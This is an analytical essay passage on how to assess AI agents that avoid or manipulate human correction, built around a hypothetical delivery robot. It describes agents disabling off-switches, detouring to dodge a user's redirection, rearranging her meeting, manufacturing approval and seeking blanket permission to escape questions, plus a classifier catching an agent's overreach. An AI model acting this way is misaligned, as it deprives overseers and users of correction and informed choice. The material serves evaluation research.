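One obvious option is to measure loss from the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tried this in a toy environment, a sushi restaurant where a belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The agent only had to walk to a goal square, but it took the dish off the belt, because nobody could restore the starting state once the customer ate the sushi. The delivery robot could go wrong in the same way. If one of the user's colleagues moves the meeting to a video call, the office is no longer an option, though the robot did nothing to cause this. Measured from the starting state, the change still counts as a loss of 0.50 for the robot, which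 it can reduce by overruling the colleague.

Comparing with a world in which the agent never acts avoids this problem but creates another. In a second grid, the agent earned a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. Under some of these penalties, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

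The remedy in both papers is the stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. It needs a forecast because some effects are delayed. In the off-switch example, suppose an auxiliary function gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. With the discount of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used, disabling the switch now is worth 1 / (1 − 0.996) = 250. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. Comparing over one step therefore gives a penalty of 1 for escaping correction. Continuing the comparison until the shutdown raises the penalty to about 250.

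Doing nothing can also be a bad standard for comparison. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. The car would crash if the agent did nothing, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in it.

For an assessor, the worst consequence of using inaction as the baseline is that an agent can avoid a question by waiting until it is too late to ask. Suppose the office closes at five, and the robot keeps the parcel at the shop until ten past without asking the user where to take it. Compared with doing nothing, the robot has closed off no options, because it did nothing. But if it had asked at lunch, the user could still have chosen the office. The baseline for a steering test should therefore be a course of events in which somebody asks the question in time.

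### Counting options in bits

Empowerment measures how much influence someone's actions can have on what happens next. It is the capacity of the channel from her actions A to the later state S′:

empowerment = the largest mutual information I(A; S′) over all ways of choosing A

When chance plays no part, this is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the user can bring about. On the ordinary route she can bring about two, so she has 1 bit. After DETOUR she can bring about only one, so she has 0 bits.

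Empowerment depends on how many results are available, not on which ones. If the robot stops her from sending the parcel to the office but lets her send it to a neighbour, she still has 1 bit of empowerment. Krakovna and colleagues make this objection with a conveyor belt example, in which an agent could swap one object for another and destroy the first without lowering anyone's empowerment.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, connect empowerment to the question of finding out what someone wants. They define goal revelation as the mutual information between a person's goal and the course of events that follows, or how much an observer could learn about her goal by watching. They prove that

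a floor set by attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ empowerment

Attainment is her chance of reaching each goal if she pursued it. The floor rises as she becomes able to reach more of her possible goals.

The upper limit means that an agent that closes off someone's choices also leaves its assessor with less evidence about what that person wants. With odds of 60 to 40, watching whether the user redirects the robot on the ordinary route provides 0.97 bits of information about which address she wants. After DETOUR, watching provides none, because the same thing happens whichever address she wants.

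Neither inequality holds in reverse. In one example, a person has four possible goals and three turns. An assistant can let her flip seven switches that have nothing to do with her goals, or let her pursue the goals. The switches give her 9 bits of empowerment but no chance of reaching any goal, while pursuing the goals gives her about 3.70 bits and certain success. An assistant that maximised her empowerment would therefore give her the switches. Similarly, the delivery robot could offer the recipient eight kinds of wrapping paper for a parcel that is going to her home regardless. That would give her 3 bits of empowerment, compared with 1 bit for a choice of address.

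An interface can reveal a lot about a person's goal without giving her what she wants. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare an interface that achieves a person's goal 90% of the time with one whose two controls are swapped. An observer learns 0.9 bits about her goal from each, but she never gets what she wants with the swapped controls.

They also compared the measures in 1,000 randomly generated environments that contained neither fault. The same state still scored best on both empowerment and revelation only 57.8% of the time. An assessor does better to measure attainment directly by checking whether the user could still get each thing she might want, as in the table for the five actions.

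### Agents that avoid what they don't understand

Some agents avoid ambiguous situations because their designers want them to. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard example. Alice writes a reward function for a robot that will cross grass and dirt to reach a target. She doesn't think of lava, so her function gives lava no sensible value, and the robot drives into it.

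Their method treats the reward function as evidence about what Alice wants. It assumes that she chose a function that works well in the places she had in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in training)

β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. The robot infers a range of possible true rewards from the function she wrote. Training contained no lava, so a reward that punishes lava fits just as well as one that ignores it, and the robot keeps both as candidates. It then plans for the worst case by picking the route whose lowest score across a sample of candidates is highest.

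The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. Robots using the method drove into lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. This was true even when they had not been given a way to recognise lava, as long as they worked from raw sensor readings. The task was much harder when a classifier first labelled every square as grass, dirt or target, because it labelled some lava as target.

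This robot and the one on the detour both leave the direct route because of a value question. Their tracks on a map could look alike, but foreclosure separates the two agents in this case. The lava is still there after the cautious robot goes around it, and Alice can still decide that the robot may cross next time, whereas on DETOUR the user loses the office.

This test doesn't always separate an AI that asks about human values from one that avoids the question. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that a robot planning for the worst case also avoids good things, such as a giant pot of gold. If someone else takes the gold before Alice hears of it, she loses the option even though the robot only kept its distance. Even if the gold stays where it is, she can't decide what to do about it until she knows it's there. The assessor should therefore measure how long it takes for someone who could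 make the decision to learn that there is one to make. A cautious agent passes if it reports what it avoided, but if it keeps quiet, the question may go unasked for years. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be key.

Caution can also lead to steering. When the delivery robot plans for the worst case, it scores ASK at 0.95, HOLD at 0.90 and DETOUR at −0.02, so it never takes the detour. But REARRANGE scores 0.98 whichever address is right, so the robot chooses it. Making the candidates agree is an effective way to remove risk. Inverse reward design helps if the robot recognises that its training never included moving someone's meeting, because it then has to consider that she might mind. If one of its candidates includes the loss of 0.30 from missing her colleagues, the worst case for REARRANGE falls to 0.68, and the robot asks. A robot that records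 her afternoon only as "home" or "office" can't make this correction, for much the same reason that the classifier hid the lava.

*Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021) describes a robot that learns the value of each terrain from human demonstrations and avoids terrain whose value is very uncertain. The method builds this caution into a single reward function at the end of training. This saves computation but makes the robot harder to assess, because a low score could mean either that the robot had learned the terrain was bad or that it was uncertain of the terrain's value.

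In *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), the best planner subtracted the variance of the reward from its expected value. Under this rule, the delivery robot's score for going to the user's home without hearing from her would fall from 0.60 to 0.60 − 0.24 = 0.36. The paper's planner chose more predictable actions than one without the penalty, but while it was unsure of the true reward, it took very safe routes that earned much less.

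### Asking about the changes that matter most

A cautious agent can recover some of this lost reward by asking, as long as it doesn't ask about everything. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes a way to choose the questions. The agent labels each feature of its surroundings, such as a door, box or carpet, as free (the agent may change it), locked (it may not) or unknown. It treats every unknown feature as locked until it hears otherwise.

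The agent then works out which unknown features are worth asking about. First it plans as if it were free to change all of them, and notes which ones its best plan would change. It then treats some of those as off-limits, plans again, and repeats this until no new features turn up. In the paper's example, the agent must switch something off in another room. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet, and the others involve moving a box or opening a door. No best plan involves a third box or another door, so the agent doesn't ask about them.

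If it can ask about only a few features, it picks those that minimise its maximum regret, meaning the most it could lose by not having asked about something else. Suppose the delivery robot has a safe route to the user's door. Crossing a flower bed would save 12 minutes, crossing the hall carpet would save 8, and it may ask about only one:

| Question | Worst case | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| May I cross the flower bed? | She says no, but would have allowed the carpet | 8 minutes |
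| May I cross the carpet? | She says no, but would have allowed the flower bed | 12 minutes |

So it asks about the flower bed.

Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 trials on a six-by-six grid with ten carpets placed at random. Their method always found a question as good as the best one from an exhaustive search, and it took far less time than that search as the number of features in the question grew. A greedy method, which adds whichever features look best at each stage, did nearly as well on short questions. It fell furthest behind when the agent could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant.

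The method ranks questions by what the agent stands to gain, which may have little to do with what the user cares about. The rule that unknown features stay locked protects her. The robot gains only 0.03 by moving her meeting instead of asking for the address, so a question about the meeting would come near the bottom of the list, and the meeting would stay where it is. This protection works only if the meeting is on the list. When no safe plan exists, the agent must keep asking until it finds one, and in the worst case it asks about every unknown feature.

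### Problems with counting options

Every action closes off some options. Krakovna and colleagues use the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs, to explain why they penalize such losses rather than forbid them. ASK also ends with the parcel in one place and not the other, but the user closes off that option herself by answering. An assessor should therefore count only the losses that occur before the people concerned have had a chance to decide, and compare them with the losses from other actions the agent could have taken.

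More seriously, the result depends on which options the assessor lists. If she adds the chance to meet colleagues in person, the user's loss from REARRANGE rises from 0.50 to 0.67, and the user's loss from DETOUR falls to 0.33. Adding enough trivial options can also make the steering agent look no worse than the patient one. If the assessor instead adds the eight kinds of wrapping paper to the two addresses, DETOUR removes one option in ten, and the user's loss is 0.10. HOLD delays all ten options by an hour, which gives the same loss.

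Turner and colleagues succeeded with random reward functions, which suggests that the list may matter less than this implies, because a broken vase or a stuck crate gets in the way of many different goals. Their result is good evidence about physical damage in small grids, but slipping past one user at lunch affects hardly any goals except hers, so random functions would probably not detect it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people value them and learning the weights from human feedback. An assessor can do something similar by getting the list from the people affected before she sees which actions it favours.

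Waiting also has drawbacks, and an agent that never closes off any choices may be useless. The discount partly accounts for this. At a discount of 0.9 per hour, a parcel that comes seven hours late scores 0.48, so by then HOLD is slightly worse for the user than DETOUR. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that discounted reachability counts only time and leaves out anything else a person would have to give up to reach an outcome. If the user can still get the parcel to the office by missing her meeting, the measure still counts the office as an available choice.

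Finally, an action that keeps one person's option open may close another's. If the user wants the parcel at the office and her husband wants it at home, a robot that obeys her closes his option. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a preprint in which an assistant that maximised one person's empowerment reduced a bystander's in 27% to 56% of computer-generated environments. An average over both people would hide this, so the assessor should work out each person's loss separately. Wherever the parcel goes, one spouse loses the option entirely and the other loses nothing. The assessor can tell from these figures whom the robot should have asked, but not whose answer should count.

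## Asking whether the people affected would have endorsed the action

The user and her husband disagree about where the parcel should go, but they would probably agree that the robot shouldn't take extra steps to stop them from correcting it.

One of Christiano's two repairs for the delivery robot relies on predicting what the user would say if someone asked her whether the robot should avoid her. She would predictably say no, whether she wants the parcel at home or at the office. She would say the same about the reading lamp, though she hasn't decided where it should go. In his article on Arbital, Christiano adds that she has no fundamental interest in how the robot decides, so what it learns here is more like a robust instruction than, strictly, one of her values.

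Counterfactual endorsement works best on questions like this, because an assessor can apply it without first settling the question the robot left open. But she has to describe the conduct fully. A user might well say yes if asked only, "May the robot take a quiet street so that you can eat in peace?" The user also needs to know that the detour wastes something and that its purpose is to prevent a correction.

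### Four versions of approval

REARRANGE is harder to judge. It is worth 0.98 to the user minus whatever she loses by seeing her colleagues only on a video call, so she should prefer it to ASK only if that loss is below 0.03.

The size of the loss depends on when the assessor asks her and what she knows. Suppose she spends a pleasant afternoon at home and decides she missed very little. She doesn't know that most of her colleagues had colds and would have joined by video anyway. If the robot had left her alone, she would have found the one healthy colleague unusually good company.

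| Whose approval | Loss from missing her colleagues | Value of REARRANGE to her | Does she prefer it to ASK? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hers at lunch, before the robot acts | 0.30 | 0.68 | No |
| Hers that evening | 0.01 | 0.97 | Yes |
| Hers at lunch, if she knew all the facts | 0.02 | 0.96 | Yes |
| Hers that evening, if the robot had not influenced her | 0.35 | 0.63 | No |

Each version has a weakness. At lunch she doesn't know about the colds. In the evening she is judging an afternoon the robot arranged for her. The third version requires someone to decide which facts count. If those facts include that the robot could have asked her at a loss of 0.05 and chose not to, she may object however well the afternoon went. The fourth version requires a forecast of an afternoon that never happened and a baseline for what the robot would have done instead.

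If a developer can choose after the event which version of the affected people to consider, they will often find one that approves. The assessor should therefore choose a version before she knows how things turned out.

### Approval that the agent produces

Approval after the event is the easiest kind to collect and the easiest for an agent to manufacture. *Heroin model*, a post on AI control, describes an AI that can either force heroin on someone or leave her alone, and then observes how strongly she seeks or avoids the drug. The AI treats her preferences as a historical fact that it can't change, but it manipulates them in practice. It can do so by assuming she has a compound objective, which is to have no heroin if she has never had any and to get more once she has. Because she seeks the drug so eagerly afterwards, the AI may conclude that forcing it on her serves her best.

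Rewarding the AI for asking first doesn't necessarily prevent this. Suppose that asking is worth 2 more than acting under every objective the AI might learn. If it gives her the drug, it learns from her pleasure that doing so was worth 5. If it asks first, she refuses, and it learns that giving her the drug is worth −5 and asking is worth −3. So the AI gives her the drug, because 5 is more than −3.

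A critic of the model objected that the woman never chooses whether the AI drugs her, so her behaviour fits equally well with an objective on which being drugged is 1,000 worse for her. The AI cannot learn which objective is right from anything she does afterwards, so what it does depends on its initial assumptions. The objection weakens the prediction that such an AI would always use the drug. It also means that her enthusiasm afterwards gives an assessor no evidence that drugging her was acceptable.

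In the discussion of *Heroin model*, one participant feels that heroin in effect replaces the person with someone else who wants different things. The reply is that this reading and the compound objective predict the same behaviour, so observation can't decide between them. The same formal structure can also describe a harmless case, in which an AI gives someone a single sock and she goes looking for another. An assessor therefore needs a view about which changes in a person are legitimate, and she can't get it from watching what the person does next.

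### Eight standards for changing preferences

Carroll and colleagues examine the choice of version systematically. They start with the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step for reward. They let the reward function depend on the person's "cognitive state" (her preferences, beliefs and emotions), which the agent's actions can change. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single way of acting is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

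One example concerns Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob currently never wants to see any, even if he were to become a believer. If he became a believer, he would always want to see them, even if he later stopped believing. The first theory scores −100, because he still dislikes it, and each later one scores 100. In a second example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek has the greatest ambition of being a poet. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would hate the life.

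Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards:

| Standard | Whose judgement counts | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Converting Bob, if the system has at least three steps |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Converting Bob even in a single step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Keeping Bob a believer if he began as one, and making Derek a poet |
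| Natural shifts reward | The person's as it would have developed without the AI | Making Derek a poet, but no credit for helping people change for the better |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, provided the AI leaves her development unchanged | Often only doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's at each moment, looking one step ahead | Clickbait, which pleases now and disappoints later |
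| Privileged reward | That of one state the designer considers correct | Whatever that state favours, including influence that leads away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every state the person could reach | Only influence to which no state objects, so often only doing nothing |

The four versions of the user's approval correspond roughly to initial reward, final reward, privileged reward and natural shifts reward. Developers choose among these standards even if they don't mean to. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks come closest to real-time reward. Training language models on human feedback comes closest to final reward, because raters compare answers after reading them. A model can then get higher ratings by flattering the raters or hiding information from them.

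The last standard is the researchers' own. A policy π is "unambiguously desirable" if, for every state θ the person could reach,

expected utility of π, judged by θ ≥ expected utility of doing nothing, judged by θ

ParetoUD then picks an unambiguously desirable policy that no other such policy beats, meaning that no other is at least as good for every state and better for one. Carroll and colleagues think its main fault is that it is too cautious. For Bob, the only policy that qualifies is doing nothing.

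This test is too lenient for the delivery robot. If the robot does nothing, the parcel stays at the shop, which scores 0. Every version of the user in the table above rates REARRANGE at 0.63 or more, so REARRANGE passes. ASK doesn't rule it out, because in the evening the user prefers REARRANGE by 0.02. DETOUR fails because every version of the user prefers ASK. An assessor can make the test stricter by comparing each action with asking instead of with doing nothing. REARRANGE then fails, because the user at lunch prefers ASK by 0.27.

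Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight standards either permit influence people may not want or rule out too much. Their examples are small and assume that the designer knows all the reward functions, so real cases would be harder. They also point out that the same mathematics can describe cases where the influence seems welcome. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

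Their model lets a person judge outcomes, but it doesn't let her directly express a preference about how her own preferences change. Christiano's question to the user calls for that kind of preference, because it asks what she thinks of the robot's methods.

### Manipulating someone or helping her decide

Armstrong doubts that anyone can draw a clean line between good and bad influence, and he sees no clear concept of manipulation that would distinguish it from helping someone sort out what she wants. He argues that when an AI asks someone about her preferences, it learns about them, she learns about them, and she forms new ones. He thinks these effects can't be cleanly separated. People's preferences are so contradictory and incomplete that forming new ones is essential, but an AI could also manipulate people through that process.

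The best reply is that the agent doesn't need to recognise manipulation if it can't expect to gain from it. It should choose questions only for their value of information, and the part of it that scores candidate objectives should meet Armstrong's own condition for an unriggable process. People might still change their minds as they answer, but the agent couldn't plan on that.

Armstrong doubts that this solves the problem. An agent that treats a yes as permission still has a reason to obtain one, even when it learns nothing from the answer. He also argues that there is no fact in the world called "our preferences" for a learning rule to aim at. His reply seems right about the agent's motives, and it gives the assessor something to check. But it doesn't help her judge whether a particular change of mind was good. If the robot asks about the lamp in neutral words and the user talks herself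 into "home", the robot has done nothing wrong, whatever she thinks of her choice next week.

### Whether hypothetical agreement counts

Even if an assessor could establish that the user would have agreed to the video call, philosophers dispute whether that would justify anything. Ronald Dworkin objected to John Rawls's use of a hypothetical contract, arguing that such a contract is no contract at all. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, restates the objection for consent. Just as water that would have been there in other circumstances doesn't help a thirsty person, the power to consent has no effect until someone uses it.

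A second objection is that hypothetical consent adds no reason of its own for acting. An unconscious patient would agree to a blood transfusion because she wants to live and cares about her family and her projects. Those are already reasons to give her the blood, and her hypothetical agreement merely follows from them. Enoch notes that her agreement could still be useful as evidence if it were easier to establish than the reasons themselves.

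Enoch nevertheless thinks that hypothetical consent sometimes matters in its own right. He compares two unconscious patients who would both have refused a transfusion, one because she is a committed Christian Scientist and the other because he is afraid of needles. Giving her the transfusion seems worse than giving it to him. Later approval doesn't explain the difference, because the difference remains even if she is perfectly happy about the transfusion afterwards. What they would choose if they were rational doesn't explain it either, since both might then accept. Enoch's explanation is that her refusal comes from a commitment she identifies with, whereas the other patient may regard his fear as something to overcome. On this view, the doctor has to respect her commitment because it is hers, whether or not it is a good reason for refusing blood.

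Enoch therefore distinguishes two concerns behind consent. One is nonalienation, the concern that a person's life should follow her own deep commitments, and hypothetical consent can serve it. The other is sovereignty, the concern that some decisions are hers to make. In his example, his daughter worries about his health and won't pass him the salt. No deep commitment of his is at stake, but whether to salt his dinner is his decision. If he insists on having the salt, it doesn't matter what he would have chosen under other conditions.

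Where the user holds her meetings is a decision like the one about the salt. It need not involve any deep commitment, so correctly predicting that she would have agreed does little to excuse the robot. Enoch thinks sovereignty matters less for unconscious patients. By the same reasoning, the robot could rely more on a prediction if the user were on a long flight. But she is at lunch on the robot's route, and if it takes a detour to avoid her, it can't then claim that she was unavailable.

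Enoch also mentions a case from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil, in which a colleague would gladly lend you a book if you asked but would resent your borrowing it without asking. An assessor who finds that the user would have said yes to the video call therefore also needs to know whether the user would have approved of the robot going ahead without an answer.

### How well anyone can predict approval

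Medicine has the most experience predicting what someone would have chosen. When a patient can't decide for herself, doctors in many countries ask a relative to make the decision she would have made. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) separates the factual question of what the patient would have decided from the moral claim that her decision should be followed. Researchers test how well relatives answer the factual question by asking patients what they would choose in imaginary scenarios and having relatives guess their answers.

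*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports a review of 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and relatives. The relatives correctly predicted the patient's wishes about 68% of the time. People the patients had chosen did no better than the next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy. However, a 1994 study listed in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* did link such discussions to better predictions.

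Shalowitz and colleagues also tried a crude rule based on what most Americans want. It predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance that she will be able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. In the scenarios where they could compare the rule with patients' relatives, which were probably easier than average, the rule was right in 78.5% of cases and the relatives in 78.4%, so knowing the patient gave the relatives no measurable advantage.

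*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study of imaginary strokes, shows more about when prediction fails. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, relatives correctly predicted the patient's choice 96% of the time. But 97.5% of patients wanted the drug, so always guessing "yes" would have been slightly more accurate. Kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce, was only 0.18. When the choice was between the drug and an adaptive clinical trial, patients were much more divided. Relatives were then right about 49% of the time, and kappa was −0.02.

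Language models may do better. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend their proposal to train a model on a patient's own writings and records. They cite a similar early prototype, built by two critics of the idea, that was up to 70.6% accurate. They also cite a study, not about medical choices, in which a model with access to interviews predicted people's attitudes and values with about 85% accuracy, close to how consistently people repeat their own answers two weeks later.

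A model can do well on averages like these without insight into individuals. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict a person's scores on a personality questionnaire from text she had written. Many models achieved low average errors by predicting scores close to what is typical of people in general. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, and only for some traits. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) asked people to forecast how changes to five experiments would affect the answers of human participants and of the models imitating them. The forecasts were more accurate for the humans, which suggests that the imitations respond to changed circumstances in ways people don't expect. An assessor who asks a model what the user would have said about a changed afternoon needs the model to respond to the change as the user would.

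The user also can't easily check the prediction later. Earp and colleagues point out that even a patient who recovers may not say what she would have said before her illness. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their wishes unpredictably. The user's opinion that evening is an equally poor check on what she would have said at lunch, especially after REARRANGE.

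### Where prediction is weakest

These results point to a circularity, because a prediction of someone's answer becomes reliable only as asking them stops being worthwhile. People predict each other well when nearly everyone wants the same thing, and in such cases there is seldom an open value question. For the delivery robot, the chance that its best guess about the address is wrong equals the value of asking her. Both are 0.4 when the robot is 60% confident and 0.05 when it is 95% confident, at which point it has no need to ask.

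Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, makes a related argument against personalised predictors in medicine. If a patient's records contain her views on the treatment, doctors and relatives should read those views directly, along with their date and context. If the records contain nothing relevant, the model relies on what is typical of other people and phrases it to sound like her. Marchegiani proposes a search tool that finds and quotes the patient's own statements. The argument dismisses prediction a little too quickly, since several weak clues might together support a conclusion that no single statement does. But an assessor would do well to adopt the tool. If the user once wrote "please don't touch my calendar", that is better evidence about REARRANGE than any simulation of her. She hadn't decided about the reading lamp, so there is no view to find or predict.

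An assessor should be especially wary of predictions from the agent being assessed. If the robot reports a 60% chance that the user would have approved of home delivery, it has only repeated the estimate it started with. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) recommends deciding what evidence to require before testing a simulated person, and matching that evidence to the task. Here, the evidence should show that the predictor does better than a guess based on what most people would want, in cases where people disagree.

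Questions about conduct partly avoid the circularity, because the user's answers need not depend on the address. But Christiano's confidence that the user would object to being avoided rests on common sense. The medical studies measured predictions about treatments, and most of the patients in their scenarios could no longer be asked what they wanted.

### The five actions

For each action, an assessor can put one question to the user at lunch, with a full description of what the robot intends to do and why, and another in the evening about how it went:

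| Action | Would she approve at lunch? | Would she approve in the evening? |
|---|---|---|
| ASK | Almost certainly | Almost certainly |
| DETOUR | No, whichever address she wants | If she wanted the parcel at home and doesn't know about the detour |
| REARRANGE | No, unless she would lose less than 0.03 by missing her colleagues | Perhaps, after an afternoon the robot arranged |
| BLANKET PERMISSION | She did | If she wanted the parcel at home |
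| HOLD | If she minds the delay less than an interruption | Probably the same |

DETOUR clearly fails at lunch. In the evening it passes six times in ten, because the parcel happens to be in the right place and the user sees nothing to complain about. An operator who measures satisfaction after delivery would miss most of its faults.

REARRANGE needs more careful judgment, because some people like an assistant that manages their calendar. The assessor has to find out what this user thinks. Her colleagues are also affected, since the robot moved their meeting too. It is even harder to predict whether the user would endorse HOLD. HOLD scores 0.05 lower than ASK in the robot's calculation, but a user who hates interruptions at lunch might gladly accept the delay.

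In BLANKET PERMISSION, nobody has to imagine her answer, because the robot asked and she said yes. But it still matters what she would have said if given a full description, since she may not have realised that the robot was only 60% sure of the address.

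## Asking whether anyone consented

An operator who claims the user would have agreed is making a prediction. If the operator claims she did agree, an assessor can check when she agreed, what she agreed to and what record exists.

In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version of the Model Spec, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that separates predictions from decisions in the same way. A model may point out that a user might regret sending an angry email, but it may not treat its prediction of what she will eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

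### What makes an agreement valid

Medicine and research ethics have the most developed account of what valid consent requires. Before an operation, the surgeon has to tell the patient what it involves and what could go wrong. The patient has to understand the explanation and decide without pressure. Her consent covers only that operation, and she can withdraw it until the operation begins. A volunteer in a drug trial can also withdraw partway through.

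An assessor can translate each condition into something to look for in an AI agent's records:

| Condition | What the assessor looks for | In the delivery example |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Who agreed, and whether the decision was theirs | The user can decide where her parcel goes, but not how her colleagues spend the afternoon |
| Information | What the agent disclosed about the open question | That it was only 60% sure of the address |
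| Understanding | Signs that the person took this in | She can say roughly how often the robot would be wrong |
| Freedom from pressure | What would have happened if she had refused | The robot would simply have asked for the address |
| Scope | Which actions and side effects the agreement covered | Choosing an address, but not moving a meeting |
| Withdrawal | How she could stop the agent, and when it had to come back to her | She can redirect it until it delivers |

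Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's advice on AI agents that spend money, recommends keeping records of this kind. The firm says the record must show what the customer reviewed and authorised, when, and under what conditions, so a ticked box or a spoken "yes" is not enough. It also recommends specifying how much discretion the agent has over anything the customer left open. A log entry that reads "12:40, user agreed that robot may use its judgement" therefore omits the most important fact, which is whether the robot told her how unsure it was.

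The assessor also has to check whether the agreement was still in force when the agent acted. Under an earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a later instruction replaces an earlier one from the same source, so a user can withdraw permission by saying so. But ChatGPT drops parts of very long conversations, and OpenAI notes that the user may not know which parts are still available to the model. If she says "don't touch my calendar" in the morning, the model may no longer have access to that instruction by the afternoon, even though it is still in her copy of the conversation.

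### Scope in the developers' published rules

OpenAI ranks instructions by who gives them. Its own rules come first, then those of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. Mowshowitz finds this order essentially unchanged in the new version. Web pages and documents have no authority of their own. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a French report on the new version, describes an agent applying security rules from a company's internal wiki. The agent finds an instruction there to turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrator rights. It has to stop and ask for confirmation, because someone may have tampered with the page.

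This ranking determines whom the model obeys, not whose consent it needs. Suppose the delivery company, as the developer, instructs the robot never to disturb customers at lunch. The robot is then authorised not to ask, but the user hasn't agreed to anything and may not know the instruction exists. An assessor should record authorisation and consent separately, and raise the lack of consent with the company.

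In one of the new version's examples of scope, the model must propose limits before booking a business trip to London, such as a budget of $4,000 and 24 hours to finish. It must then stay within them even if going further would serve the user's interests. A vague instruction doesn't widen the scope. In another, a user tells the model to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The model may not invent a death in the family. It has to admit that it failed and ask whether she is willing to pay.

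An agent can't ask about everything, and in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI expects agents to fill in missing details while controlling side effects. One way to do this is to act openly on an assumption. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the example of a user comparing job offers. The model may rely on a priority she mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it shows her the assumption and lets her correct it. The delivery robot could similarly display "home" on its screen as it passes her table.

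OpenAI has also moved its rule on controlling and communicating side effects from the top level, which nobody else can override, to the user level, where a user can explicitly set it aside. Mowshowitz regrets this, though he reports an assessment from Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, that the change made no practical difference. This is difficult for an assessor because side effects often reach people other than the user. A user can accept a risk to her own files, but she can't consent for colleagues who lose a meeting. OpenAI's other rules against harm still apply when she sets this one aside.

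*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's rules of action. An assessor can check a log to see whether a model followed a rule such as a spending limit. A standard of good character requires more judgement, because she has to decide what a conscientious assistant would have considered out of bounds. Such a standard may still guide a model better in situations that nobody foresaw.

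Anthropic also uses separate software to enforce limits on its coding agent, Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a classifier that checks each action before it runs and is meant to block those that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. When an action is blocked, Claude usually finds a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked for read-only access to billing, and the classifier detected that Claude was trying to use a role with full administrative control.

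Limits like those for the London trip would rule out REARRANGE, because the user asked only for a delivery. A check for irreversible or destructive actions would stop it only if the classifier identified the change from an office meeting to a video call as hard to reverse. In either case, the published rule is evidence of what the developer intended, not of what the agent did. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec.

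### A yes that ends the questions

The consent in BLANKET PERMISSION is formally valid. The user is entitled to decide where her parcel goes, she said yes, and the robot can show the record. But her agreement also covers every later question about the address, so the robot never has to ask one.

An agent that avoids correction has a reason to seek this kind of agreement. The best-guess robot, which counts only a home delivery as success, scores DETOUR at 0.98 and ASK at 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55. Suppose its developer adds a penalty of 0.50 for delivering without the user's agreement. DETOUR falls to 0.48, and the robot asks, as the developer intended. But if the user can give blanket permission and lets the robot pass once she has, the robot scores 1.00 by getting that permission, and it still avoids the question she might answer with "office".

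The assessor can use the same numbers to check whether the user understood. If she values an undisturbed lunch at 0.05, she should let the robot judge for itself only if it will be right more than 95% of the time. If the robot is right 60% of the time, she would have to value the lunch at more than 0.40. If she values it less than that and still said yes, she probably overestimated the robot. The assessor can ask her how often she expected the robot to be wrong.

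Standing permission can still be useful. Suppose the robot makes 20 deliveries, and is 97% sure of the address for 15 of them and 60% sure for the other 5:

| What the user has agreed to | Questions | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in advance, so the robot asks each time | 20 | 20 × 0.95 = 19.00 |
| Blanket permission | 1 | 15 × 0.97 + 5 × 0.60 = 17.55 |
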